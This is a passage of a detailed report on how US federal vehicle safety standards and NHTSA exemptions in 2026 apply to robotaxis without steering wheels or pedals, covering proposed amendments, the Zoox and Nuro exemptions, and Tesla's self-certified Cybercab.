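Under Standard No. 102, a car with an automatic gearbox must show the driver the gear positions and which one is selected whenever the gearbox can shift or is out of park. The display is required because drivers who mistake reverse for drive can accelerate into something. On 16 March 2026 NHTSA proposed adding "or in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls" to the list of cases in which the display is unnecessary. In such a vehicle the ADS selects the gear and keeps a record of it, so no driver can make this mistake.

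NHTSA argues that the display shows only the current gear, not the next manoeuvre, although passengers or pedestrians might use it to see which way the car is about to move. Makers could still show the direction of travel if they think passengers want to know. The rest of No. 102, including the requirement that the starter not work while the car is in gear, would not change.

The nine words do not mention an ADS, although NHTSA's summary does. Read literally, they would also excuse a van with no ADS that a person drives remotely, because the legal definition of manual controls covers only controls that an occupant can use. This would probably do little harm, since a display inside the van would not help the remote driver.

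NHTSA expects that, without the amendment, manufacturers would apply for exemptions rather than install an unneeded gear display. The savings would therefore come mostly from avoiding those applications. This also implies that NHTSA considers the display mandatory today, even in a car without a human driver.

### Defrosters and wipers

Standard No. 103 requires a system that clears frost and mist from the windshield, and No. 104 requires power-driven wipers and a washer. Both are meant to give the driver a clear view ahead. In a second notice of 16 March, NHTSA proposed to exclude vehicles without manual controls from both standards. Makers could still install wipers so that passengers can see out, but the wipers would not have to meet the federal performance requirements.

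An ADS detects what is on the road with cameras and other sensors, which can get wet, dirty or iced over. NHTSA wrote in the Federal Register that failing to monitor the sensors and keep them clear "could constitute a vehicle safety defect", in which case the maker would have to recall the vehicles. The agency also expects makers to help passengers get out safely, by letting them see outside or by other means, such as using the sensors to warn them of hazards.

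These duties are much vaguer than the requirements for a windshield. In the current defroster test, run at about −18 °C, an ordinary car must clear 80% of the most important area of the glass within 20 minutes. No standard specifies how much of a camera lens must be clear, or how soon. This gap existed before the proposal, because no standard covers the same sensors on cars with both an ADS and a steering wheel. NHTSA could close the gap through the ADS performance requirements it began preparing in March.

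The notice would also change the defroster test for ordinary cars by replacing industry procedures from 1964 and 1967 with one from 2025. Defrosters must now clear 80% of the most important area of the windshield within 20 minutes and 95% of a wider area within 40 minutes. Under the new test, they would have to clear all of the first area and 80% of the second within 30 minutes. The permitted test temperatures, now −21 to −15 °C, would extend down to −28 °C. NHTSA believes carmakers already use the newer procedure, but the change gives them a reason to comment on a notice otherwise about robotaxis.

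The proposed effective dates also differ. The gear display amendment would take effect when NHTSA publishes the final rule, but the windshield amendments would apply only to vehicles built at least 180 days after publication. For example, if both final rules appeared on 15 January 2027, a manufacturer could leave out the gear display that day but would still need wipers and a defroster on every vehicle built before 14 July.

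### Tyre placards

No. 110 requires a placard with tyre and load information on the driver's side of every vehicle rated at up to 4,536 kg, but a vehicle without manual controls has no driver's side. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), published on 1 April, proposes letting makers put the placard on the left side or ask NHTSA to approve another place. The second option may be useful for shuttles that travel equally well in both directions, since their left side depends on which way they are going.

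The vehicle would still need the placard, because whoever maintains the tyres has to know the right pressure. The only benefit NHTSA mentions is that fewer vehicles would need an exemption from the standard. This is a fair reason, since a company should not have to apply for an exemption over where a label goes.

CTA, the consumer technology trade association, wrote to NHTSA to support the windshield and placard proposals and the planned lamp amendment. It argued that updating the standards would improve mobility for older people, people with disabilities and others who cannot drive. Robotaxis might well do this, but the argument applies to the whole programme and is little help in judging any one of these requirements.

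### Lamps and the cyan signal

NHTSA announced its proposal on No. 108, the lighting standard, on 23 October and published it on 26 October, with comments due by 25 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), certain requirements for the controls of turn signals, hazard lights and headlight beams would apply only to vehicles with manual controls. Other road users still need a robotaxi's lamps, but the ADS operates them, so a stalk or switch for a driver is useless.

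The proposal would also allow "ADS marker lamps", which show that the automated system is driving and that nobody inside has to watch the road. They would be cyan, a greenish blue that many reports call turquoise. A maker that chose to install them would follow these rules:

- The vehicle has four to eight lamps, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side.
- A single lamp at the front or rear sits on the centreline. A pair sits at equal height with even spacing.
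- Every lamp is at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground.
- The lamps shine steadily, and all of them switch on and off together.
- They go out as soon as an occupant has to monitor the driving again.

Cars with a steering wheel could use the lamps too, so this part of the proposal applies to many vehicles besides robotaxis. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 on cars with Drive Pilot, its automated system. Potter adds that NHTSA would drop a requirement to test certain headlamps at 12.8 volts, so that makers could use voltages that suit LEDs. The article describes dropping the brake pedal requirement as NHTSA's "earlier decision", but it was still only a proposal.

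A shared signal could help a pedestrian trying to make eye contact with a driver, or a police officer who sees the person at the wheel reading. But the cyan lamps would be optional, so people could not assume that a car without them has a human driver. NHTSA says it does not have enough information to require the lamps on all automated vehicles, and it has not estimated their safety benefit.

### Whether any standard requires a steering wheel

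No federal standard appears to say outright that a vehicle must have a steering wheel, although the July headlines and Morrison's remarks to CNBC suggested that federal rules require one. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) uses the brake standard as its example of a standard that requires a manual control. According to Cannon's article on the brake proposal, NHTSA confirmed that no standard requires an accelerator pedal either.

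The difficulty comes from rules written for vehicles with a steering wheel. Part 571 defines the driver as "the occupant of the motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". By this definition, a robotaxi without a steering wheel has no driver, so it is unclear how to apply a rule about what the driver must be able to see or reach. A company could argue that such a rule requires nothing of a car that has no driver. NHTSA evidently disagrees about the gear display rule, since it expects companies to seek exemptions from it.

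Other provisions refer to the steering wheel more directly. No. 108 requires a car's turn signals to switch off automatically when the steering wheel turns back after a bend. No. 126, on electronic stability control, describes a test in which a machine turns the steering wheel. Removing the "steering wheel requirement" would therefore take several amendments, some of which would have to add a new test as well as delete existing text.

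### Stability control, mirrors and warning displays

The most complete list of remaining obstacles is in the research on 81 standards that NHTSA commissioned from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. In 2019 the agency expected the institute to finish in mid-2021, but the fourth and last volume appeared on 11 December 2025. NHTSA (2025) then asked the public what the researchers might have missed, because new companies and business models had kept appearing in the meantime. The comment period closed on 13 February 2026.

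In 2019 NHTSA distinguished standards that require a manual control from standards whose tests need one. The difference affects certification because a manufacturer does not have to run the government's test. It must take reasonable care, and it may not certify a vehicle if it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. A company could therefore certify a robotaxi's stability control using its own measurements, even though NHTSA could not check the result by its published method. It could not certify a vehicle that lacks equipment the standard requires.

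Stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid or spin. In the test for No. 126, the car coasts at 80 km/h while a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other, holds it there briefly and returns it to the centre. The machine turns the wheel further on each successive run, and the car must stop rotating soon after the wheel is straight. Because the procedure is defined by steering wheel angles, it cannot be applied directly to a car without a steering wheel.

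NHTSA listed six ways to test vehicles without manual controls in 2019:

- let the ADS drive as it normally would
- program the manoeuvre into a special test mode
- steer and brake the vehicle through an external controller
- simulate the test
- review the maker's technical documents
- test a similar vehicle that has manual controls

Normal driving is a poor way to test stability control (No. 126), because a well-designed ADS would hardly ever steer as violently as the test requires. Simulation and documents would leave NHTSA dependent on the manufacturer's work, and a similar vehicle with manual controls to test instead may not exist. A test mode or an external controller looks more promising. With either one, NHTSA would still have to replace the test's steering wheel angles with another measure, such as the angle of the front wheels. The last research volume includes test methods for No.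 126, but the agency has not published a proposal.

No. 111 requires mirrors and a rear-view camera image for the driver. The Zoox vehicle and Tesla's Cybercab lack mirrors, and an ADS does not need them to see behind the car. But NHTSA pointed out in 2019 that passengers in a parked car also use the outside mirrors to check whether they can safely open the door, and that such benefits "must be considered" before it decides whether a car without manual controls still needs the equipment. The agency could treat mirrors as it proposes to treat the windshield, by dropping the requirement and expecting makers to warn passengers in some other way. However, a cyclist who runs into an opening door can be badly hurt, so requiring door warnings would be safer.

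No. 101 governs where a vehicle's controls, warning lights and other displays must be and how makers must label and illuminate them. For a vehicle with no driver, NHTSA would have to decide who should see each warning, and as in the brake proposal, the answer may vary by warning. No. 138 requires a low tyre pressure warning in the driver's view, for example, but that warning is probably more useful to the company's maintenance staff than to someone on a ten-minute ride.

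According to NHTSA, Volume 1 of the research covers No. 138 and No. 114, the standard on theft and vehicles that roll away. No. 114 requires someone to press the brake before an automatic gearbox can leave park, which prevents a child from setting the car in motion by moving the lever. A robotaxi has no lever to move, but the rule is still written for a vehicle with a brake that someone can press. The proposed changes to No. 135 would not amend No. 114.

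The last volume covers a wider range of vehicles. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it deals with brakes and stability control on heavy vehicles, motorcycles, school buses, and platform lifts for passengers in wheelchairs. It also examines nine crash protection standards for problems with unconventional seating. The 2022 rule did not settle all of these problems. For example, the standards on head restraints and seat belt anchorages may need further changes to suit cabins where people sit face to face.

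### Where each standard stood in December 2026

NHTSA published 14 final rules on safety standards on 3 June 2026, which may have added to the confusion over the summer. Covington describes them as part of an effort to remove obsolete text. None of them adopted the amendments for vehicles without manual controls listed as proposals in the table.

| Standard | Present obstacle for vehicles without manual controls | Status in December 2026 |
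|---|---|---|
| No. 101, controls and displays | Rules on position and visibility assume a driver | No proposal published |
| No. 102, gear selection | Gear display in the driver's view | Proposed 16 March |
| No. 103, windshield defrosting | Defroster for the driver's view | Proposed 16 March |
| No. 104, windshield wiping | Wipers and washer for the driver's view | Proposed 16 March |
| No. 108, lamps | Driver's controls for turn signals, hazard lights and headlight beams | Proposed 26 October |
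| No. 110, tyres and loading | Placard on the driver's side | Proposed 1 April |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and camera image for the driver | No proposal published |
| No. 114, theft and rolling away | Someone must press the brake before the gearbox leaves park | No proposal published |
| No. 126, stability control | Test requires a steering wheel | No proposal published |
| No. 135, light vehicle brakes | Foot control for the service brake | Proposed 26 June |
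| No. 138, tyre pressure | Warning in the driver's view | No proposal published |
| Nos. 105, 121 and 136, brakes and stability control of heavy vehicles | Requirements and tests assume a driver | Research finished; no proposal published |
| 200 series, forward-facing seats | Old wording assumed a steering wheel and a driver's seat | Final rule of 2022 in force |
| 200 series, unconventional seating | Some tests and definitions may not suit the cabin | Research finished; no proposal published |

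In its June announcement, NHTSA suggested that exemptions for individual vehicles might become unnecessary once it completes the amendments under way. The six amendments proposed so far would not be enough to make them unnecessary. A small robotaxi with forward-facing seats would benefit most, especially if its maker kept the mirrors. It would no longer need a brake pedal, a gear display or a driver's switches for the lamps, but questions would remain about its warning displays and its stability control test. Without mirrors, it would also need a change to Standard No. 111 or an exemption. Sidley expected that "many barriers would still remain" after the March proposals, and this is still true after those of June and October.

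The claim therefore depends on proposals that NHTSA has not yet published. On 31 July NHTSA wrote that it had "several additional rulemakings underway" to remove barriers in the standards, and the lamp proposal was presumably one of them. In September it mentioned eight rulemakings in all. It has published its proposals so far in five notices, because Nos. 103 and 104 share one, so up to three more could follow. Mirrors, displays and stability control would be obvious subjects. But NHTSA is also preparing rules on crash reporting, on demonstration exemptions for vehicles built in the United States and on the performance of ADS. If the eight include those, they may not include any on mirrors, displays or stability control.

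Some designs will probably need exemptions for years. NHTSA has published no proposal on the foot brake requirements for heavy trucks or on cabins in which passengers face each other. A company that builds a heavy truck without a brake pedal, or a vehicle with such a cabin, could need an exemption even if every amendment proposed in 2026 took effect.

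## Exemptions for Nuro, General Motors and Zoox

A company whose vehicle does not meet a safety standard can ask NHTSA for one of two exemptions. A commercial exemption lets the company sell the vehicles or charge for rides in them, while a demonstration exemption covers research, public trials and similar uses. By August 2026, only two makers of driverless vehicles had obtained a commercial exemption: Nuro in 2020, for a small delivery vehicle, and Zoox in July 2026, for its robotaxi. General Motors applied twice without success.

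### How a commercial exemption works

The commercial exemption comes from section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code. NHTSA calls it a General Exemption and administers it under part 555 of its regulations. A manufacturer must show at least one of the following:

- Meeting the standard would cause it substantial economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
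- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety.
- Meeting the standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as vehicles without an exemption.

The hardship ground is open only to companies that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in the year before they applied. NHTSA wrote on 31 July 2026 that makers of automated vehicles have typically used one or more of the others. The low-emission ground allows a reasonable loss of safety. The last ground allows none, but NHTSA compares whole vehicles, so a maker can leave out something the standards require if the rest of the vehicle makes up for it.

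NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Vehicle Safety Act. The public interest test is broad. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* invites arguments about innovation, jobs, the environment and access for disabled people, as well as safety.

When NHTSA receives an application, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register and puts the application in a public docket, without the parts the company has asked to keep confidential. If the application is complete, NHTSA asks for comments in the same notice. If it isn't, NHTSA first gets the missing information from the company, then asks for comments in a second notice. After the comment period, it grants or denies the exemption and publishes its reasons. A grant takes effect on publication unless NHTSA sets a later date. A company that is turned down may apply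 again with new evidence.

Hardship exemptions last up to three years and others up to two. These limits apply only to building the vehicles. Vehicles already built can stay on the road afterward, but the terms of the exemption still apply to them for life. A company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption ends keeps it until NHTSA decides. NHTSA can end or change an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person may petition NHTSA to do so.

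The law also limits the number of exempt vehicles to 2,500 in any 12-month period, except in hardship cases. The cap refers to vehicles "sold", but robotaxi companies generally keep theirs. NHTSA therefore counts every exempt vehicle that a company builds and uses commercially, including those that only carry paying passengers. It interprets "selling" in the last of the four grounds the same way. Otherwise, a company that sells rides but no vehicles could not use that ground.

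### How a demonstration exemption differs

Section 30114(a) lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show and display. The agency calls these Special Exemptions. It discusses each request with the applicant and sends a letter with its decision and conditions, without holding a public comment period.

| | Commercial exemption | Demonstration exemption |
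|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 49 U.S.C. 30113 and 49 CFR part 555 | 49 U.S.C. 30114(a) |
| Permitted use | Sale, lease or paid service | Research, demonstrations and five other purposes |
| Procedure | Public notice, comments and a published decision | Discussion with the applicant and a letter |
| Number of vehicles | 2,500 in any 12-month period, except in hardship cases | In Zoox's case, the vehicles listed in the letter |
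| Period | Two or three years of production | As the letter provides |

For years NHTSA offered the demonstration exemption only for imported vehicles, because its regulations for the exemption covered only imports. This made it easier for a company to test a prototype on American roads if it built the prototype abroad rather than in the United States. From 2016 through 2025 NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for over 360 projects in 31 states. On 24 April 2025 it announced that it would also consider vehicles built in the United States. It made this change without first amending its regulations, and is still preparing a proposed rule to do so.

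### Nuro and General Motors

Nuro, a California company, applied in October 2018 for a commercial exemption for the R2, an electric delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h). Because the R2 was slow, it only had to meet No. 500, a short standard for low-speed vehicles. In February 2020 NHTSA used the low-emission ground to exempt it from requirements on mirrors, the windshield and the rear-view camera display, and allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. This was about as easy a case as NHTSA could have had, since the R2 was slow and had no occupants to protect in a crash.

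General Motors, which wanted to carry passengers at ordinary speeds, applied in January 2018 for an exemption for a version of its Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA did not ask for public comments until March 2019, and the company withdrew the application in 2020. In February 2022 General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise applied again, this time for the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi with seats that faced each other. NHTSA opened the comment period that July but never granted the exemption, InsideEVs reported when Zoox received one.

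Cruise was partly to blame for the second failure. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors dropped the Origin in July 2024 in favour of a robotaxi based on the next Bolt. But the accident doesn't explain the whole delay, because the application had already been pending for twenty months when it happened.

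### Why reviews were slow and what NHTSA changed

Carmakers had complained about the pace of these reviews, according to ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Seeks Public Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis*. NHTSA now largely agrees and gives two reasons for the delays.

One reason was that NHTSA tried to write a single set of conditions for the whole life of the exempt vehicles. This works for a car with, say, an unusual headlamp, which will be the same in ten years. But an automated vehicle may start on a few slow streets and, after several software updates, drive on motorways at night. NHTSA had to anticipate such changes before it could grant an exemption. The other reason was that applications lacked information the agency needed, which led to long exchanges with the companies.

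NHTSA announced remedies for both problems on 13 June 2025. It would attach conditions to exemptions that it could revise later, and it would tell companies more clearly what to submit. It began using the new approach at once, but the notice asking for comments on the non-binding guidance appeared only in July 2026.

For automated vehicles, NHTSA suggests that companies describe where and in what weather the vehicle will drive, what its sensors can detect, how remote staff will assist it, and how the company decides the system is safe enough. It also asks for the hardest braking the ADS can command and the vehicle's shortest stopping distance from top speed. Some of the requested details concern gaps AAMVA criticised in the brake proposal, such as whether a person on board can take control and whether emergency crews can move the vehicle.

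Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) welcomes the clarity but notes that the list also shows how much work an application takes. Requiring companies to collect all this before they apply may save NHTSA time without saving the companies much.

### Zoox's attempt to certify its robotaxi

Zoox at first tried to do without an exemption. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified its robotaxi as meeting all the federal standards. NHTSA responded with a special order (a formal demand for information) asking for the basis of this claim. The order quotes Zoox's explanation that its engineers had relied on physical tests, computer simulations and engineering analyses.

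Such evidence could not replace the foot control that Standard No. 135 requires, so Zoox presumably thought some requirements did not apply to a vehicle no human could drive.

NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023, according to Korosec (2025) in *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*. In December 2024 it issued an inspection report that listed several "apparent noncompliances", as Asianet Newsable (2025) reported. On 6 August 2025, NHTSA closed the investigation and gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, the agency's first for vehicles built in the United States. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met the standards, according to Gullapalli (2025) in *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox's self-driving vehicles*.

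Neither Zoox nor NHTSA conceded the legal point. In its exemption request, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, and it also described NHTSA's contrary position. The outcome let Zoox operate lawfully but apparently left open whether a manufacturer may treat a requirement written for drivers as irrelevant to a vehicle without a driver. Zoox certified the vehicles in July 2022, and the matter was not settled until August 2025, which was longer than either of General Motors' applications lasted.

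The demonstration exemption applied only to vehicles that NHTSA listed in an appendix to its letter. Zoox could not run them as a commercial service, so it gave free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. By the end of July 2026, it had carried more than half a million people and had a fleet of 105 vehicles.

### The application for a commercial exemption

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on the ground of equal overall safety on 22 August 2025, about two weeks after the dispute ended. Its vehicle is electric, so the company might also have tried the more lenient low-emission ground that Nuro had used.

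NHTSA announced the application in September in *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025), but did not request comments until 11 March 2026. In between, the agency sent Zoox questions about the vehicle, the ADS and its operations. The docket contains answers dated 15 January and further appendices from later that month, including a guide for emergency crews, a rescue sheet and a plan for dealing with the police. NHTSA received 120 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox, Inc.– Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026).

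The whole process took 342 days, including 201 before the comment period opened. This fits NHTSA's explanation that follow-up questions cause much of the delay. The new approach also seems to have helped with the conditions, because NHTSA decided less than four months after the comment period closed. Zoox applied without the July 2026 guidance, so a later applicant could be faster.

### What the exemption covers

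NHTSA announced Zoox's exemption on 30 July 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), it runs from 31 July 2026 through 31 July 2028. It excuses Zoox from parts of eight standards, all of which NHTSA plans to amend. The agency had published proposals for four of them by December.

| Standard | Plans for amendment by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No. 103, windshield defrosting | Proposed 16 March |
| No. 104, windshield wiping | Proposed 16 March |
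| No. 108, lamps | Proposed 26 October |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Announced; no proposal published |
| No. 135, light vehicle brakes | Proposed 26 June |
| No. 201, impacts with the interior | Announced, for sun visors; no proposal published |
| No. 205, window glass | On the regulatory agenda; no proposal published |
| No. 208, crash protection | Announced, for warning labels; no proposal published |

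NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists most of the announced plans, and also lists No. 101 on displays and No. 126 on stability control. NHTSA therefore plans to address mirrors, displays and stability control, but it has not yet published the text. Sidley found all eight of Zoox's standards on the agency's agenda, seven of them in rulemakings specifically about automated vehicles. The eighth must be No. 205, since NHTSA's announcement covers the other seven.

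Zoox must still certify its vehicle to every standard, or part of a standard, from which it is not exempt. These include Nos. 126 and 102. Under No. 126, Zoox needs a basis other than the steering wheel test for certifying stability control. Under No. 102, it needs either a gear display that meets the standard or an interpretation, contrary to NHTSA's apparent reading, that the standard does not require one. The exemption has therefore reduced the old disagreement about certification but not ended it.

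### What NHTSA found about safety

NHTSA granted the exemption because it found the robotaxi would be as safe overall as a vehicle that meets all the standards. Morrison went further in a Reuters interview, saying that the robotaxi's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (*Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, Claims Journal, 2026).

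This finding covers matters such as whether the robotaxi can stop as quickly as a car with a brake pedal. NHTSA did not find that the ADS drives as well as a person. In the decision, which Axios quotes, the agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for an ADS and that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption.

The agency's reading makes sense if the comparison is with another automated vehicle, because it would be odd to demand proof of good driving only from companies that also remove the pedals. But the statute refers to the "overall safety level of nonexempt vehicles", and nearly all of those have human drivers. One could argue that a vehicle's overall safety includes how well it avoids crashes, so the comparison should include the ADS. The public interest test also lets NHTSA consider how well the ADS drives, and NHTSA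 requests detailed information about the ADS for that purpose in its guidance.

### Conditions that NHTSA can revise

NHTSA addressed how the vehicles drive mainly through conditions on the exemption. The lasting part of the exemption is the decision in the Federal Register, which includes a term subjecting the vehicles to continuing oversight. The details are in a separate operational authorization, which states what the company may do for now. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant, so the company can start immediately. If the company later asks to drive in a new city, for example, NHTSA can revise the authorization instead of repeating the whole exemption procedure.

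The law firm Baker Donelson and the Reuters report describe the main conditions for Zoox:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must publish maps of the areas where it operates and may not sell the vehicles to the public.
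- It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report crashes within set periods, with video and any police report, and send monthly figures on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.
- NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. This is much quicker than ending the exemption, which requires NHTSA to make one of the two findings in part 555. If the robotaxis began blocking ambulances in one city, the agency could withdraw permission for that city without affecting service elsewhere.

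The same flexibility also limits public input. People could comment on Zoox's application and on what conditions NHTSA should set, but the guidance provides for no comment period when the agency revises an authorization. NHTSA will put each new version in the docket, where anyone can read it after the decision. Expansion to new places and higher speeds will happen through these revisions, so the agency will make some of the most important decisions about the service after public comment has closed. NHTSA could reasonably add a short comment period for major expansions without delaying urgent restrictions.

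Oddly, Zoox must send NHTSA monthly data on how its ADS drives because its vehicle lacks a brake pedal and certain other equipment. A company using the same ADS in a car that meets the standards would have to report crashes under NHTSA's general order but would face none of the conditions attached to an exemption. Tesla, which chose not to apply for an exemption, is in the same position.

If the proposed amendments let Zoox certify its next vehicles without an exemption, the exemption's reporting duty and NHTSA's power under it to stop the fleet would not cover those vehicles. NHTSA would lose this oversight unless it had already adopted a general rule with similar terms. Baker Donelson write that the agency wants the reports partly to help it develop a national standard for automated driving, so they may provide some of the evidence for such a rule.

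### Objections to the grant

Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment, although there was no evidence yet that the vehicles were safe. The Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO also opposed the exemption in its comment. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, supported the procedure as an appropriate way to accommodate new technology, provided NHTSA administers it properly.

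Critics could point to the timing of Zoox's approval. After Morrison's letter of 8 July about interference with emergency services, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. NHTSA approved Zoox's commercial service before the end of July.

The recall shows that the ADS still had a serious weakness after carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers, but also that a company which controls its whole fleet can correct such a weakness quickly. Refusing the exemption might not have kept the robotaxis off the road, since Zoox already had permission to give free rides. But the grant allowed a larger fleet, and a fault in thousands of vehicles is a bigger problem than the same fault in 105. Chase's objection is therefore strongest as an argument for increasing the numbers in stages, which NHTSA can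 do through the operational authorization.

### Up to 5,000 vehicles in two years

Zoox can deploy up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. NHTSA's announcement of the grant allows up to 2,500 "annually for two years", and Morrison told Reuters the same. *Zoox* (2026), the agency's March request for comments, described an application for no more than 2,500 vehicles "for each 12-month period" of a two-year exemption. Bloomberg's story in TTNews, *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, also gave the total as 5,000. The AP story on ABC News incorrectly gave 2,500 as the maximum for the two years.

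The AP's mistake is easy to make because 2,500 is the number in the statute. But Zoox cannot divide the 5,000 between the two years as it likes. If it builds 1,000 robotaxis in the first year, it may still build only 2,500 in the second, for a total of 3,500.

Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year at its plant near Silicon Valley. At that rate, the plant would use up each of the two yearly allowances in three months. To stay within the limit, it would have to stop for the other nine months or run at a quarter of its capacity all year.

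For now the cap probably matters less than these figures suggest. Zoox had 105 vehicles in July 2026, and it would have to add about 200 a month to reach 2,500 within a year. The cap becomes a serious obstacle if the company succeeds in its first cities and wants to run the plant at full capacity. Bills in Congress would raise the cap. It applies only to exempt vehicles, so amended standards would remove it for any vehicle that complied with them. This helps explain why Zoox, according to IAA Mobility's *Zoox Receives First Commercial U.S. Approval for Purpose-Built Robotaxi* (2026), wants to keep working with NHTSA on the standards even though it now has its exemption.

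If the standards have not changed enough by 2028, Zoox will need to renew its exemption. To be sure of keeping it while NHTSA considers the request, Zoox would have to apply by about 1 June 2028.

### Vehicles already built and the next applicant

Zoox also benefited from the interim final rule on vehicles already built, which NHTSA issued with the grant. The statute lets NHTSA decide which vehicles an exemption covers, but the old wording of part 555 would have required Zoox to keep its existing robotaxis for free rides and build new ones for paying customers. The new rule allows NHTSA to move vehicles from a demonstration exemption to a commercial one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked for more time to comment, and NHTSA extended the deadline from 31 August to 30 September.

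The rule lets a company build vehicles while NHTSA reviews its application, which reduces the delay. The company risks building vehicles it cannot sell or run commercially if the agency refuses. A large stock of finished vehicles could put some pressure on NHTSA to approve them, though the legal test is the same.

Zoox needed state and local approvals as well as federal permission before it could charge fares. Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*, noted that permits in California were still outstanding. IAA Mobility reported on 6 August that Zoox planned to begin paid service in Las Vegas the following month and had 500,000 people on its waiting list. The same article attributes the approval to an exemption process that the government created in 2025 for American vehicles. That description fits the demonstration exemption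 rather than the commercial exemption, which American companies could apply for long before 2025, as Nuro and General Motors did.

When NHTSA announced the Zoox decision, it was also reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle that an ADS would drive with no human driver on board. Like Nuro's R2, the vehicle falls under Standard No. 500, so it should need fewer requirements waived than Zoox's. NHTSA had not finished its initial evaluation and planned to ask for public comments afterwards.

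## Tesla's Cybercab and the federal query about its certification

Tesla began charging for rides in the Cybercab on 3 September 2026 without asking for an exemption. Instead, it certified that the car meets every federal standard that applies to it, although the car has no brake pedal and Standard No. 135 still requires a foot control for the brakes. NHTSA has ordered the company to explain under oath how it reached that conclusion. Tesla marked its whole reply confidential, so the public cannot check its reasoning.

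### The car and the road tests

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, according to the AFP story *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (Digital Journal, 2026). Tesla's *2026 Cybercab Emergency Response Guide* describes a gold two-door, two-seat coupe with cameras on the front fenders and no side mirrors.

In October 2025 Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said that the Cybercab could have a steering wheel and pedals if the rules required them. Elon Musk, the chief executive, contradicted her on 6 November. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla has major obstacle in its way* reported that Tesla had not applied for an exemption. A car that meets the federal standards needs no approval from NHTSA, so the article was only partly right to conclude that nobody could legally operate the Cybercab until the agency approved it. The main issue was whether Tesla could certify that a car without a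 steering wheel or pedals met the standards.

Tesla had a commercial reason to try to avoid needing an exemption. An exemption would normally cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, and Musk has said the company eventually plans to have two million Cybercabs in the United States. Reaching that number at 2,500 a year would take 800 years. Kothari is sceptical of Musk's figure in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, but reaching even one per cent of it would take eight years.

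Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (April 2026) reported that Tesla had engineered the Cybercab to comply with "updated" federal standards and would certify it without an exemption. But NHTSA had by then updated only its crash protection standards for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, and the brake proposal came two months later.

Tesla started producing the Cybercab at its Texas factory in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. At the time of the June proposal, Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin still used Model Y cars with ordinary controls. Over the summer, Tesla engineers tested Cybercabs on public roads in the city.

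Tesla may not have needed certified cars for these tests. Section 30112(b)(10) of title 49, which Congress added in 2015, allows some manufacturers to put non-complying vehicles on the road "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation". The manufacturer must already have been making and distributing certified vehicles in the United States when Congress passed the provision. Tesla qualifies, but Zoox does not because it had no certified vehicles on the market then.

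A manufacturer doesn't have to apply for this allowance, and it is unclear whether Tesla relied on it. The company may have considered its test cars certified already. If Tesla did use the allowance, it had to agree not to sell those cars after testing. The allowance does not cover the passenger service that followed, because a company that charges fares is no longer using its cars solely for testing.

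### Passenger service in Austin and Dallas

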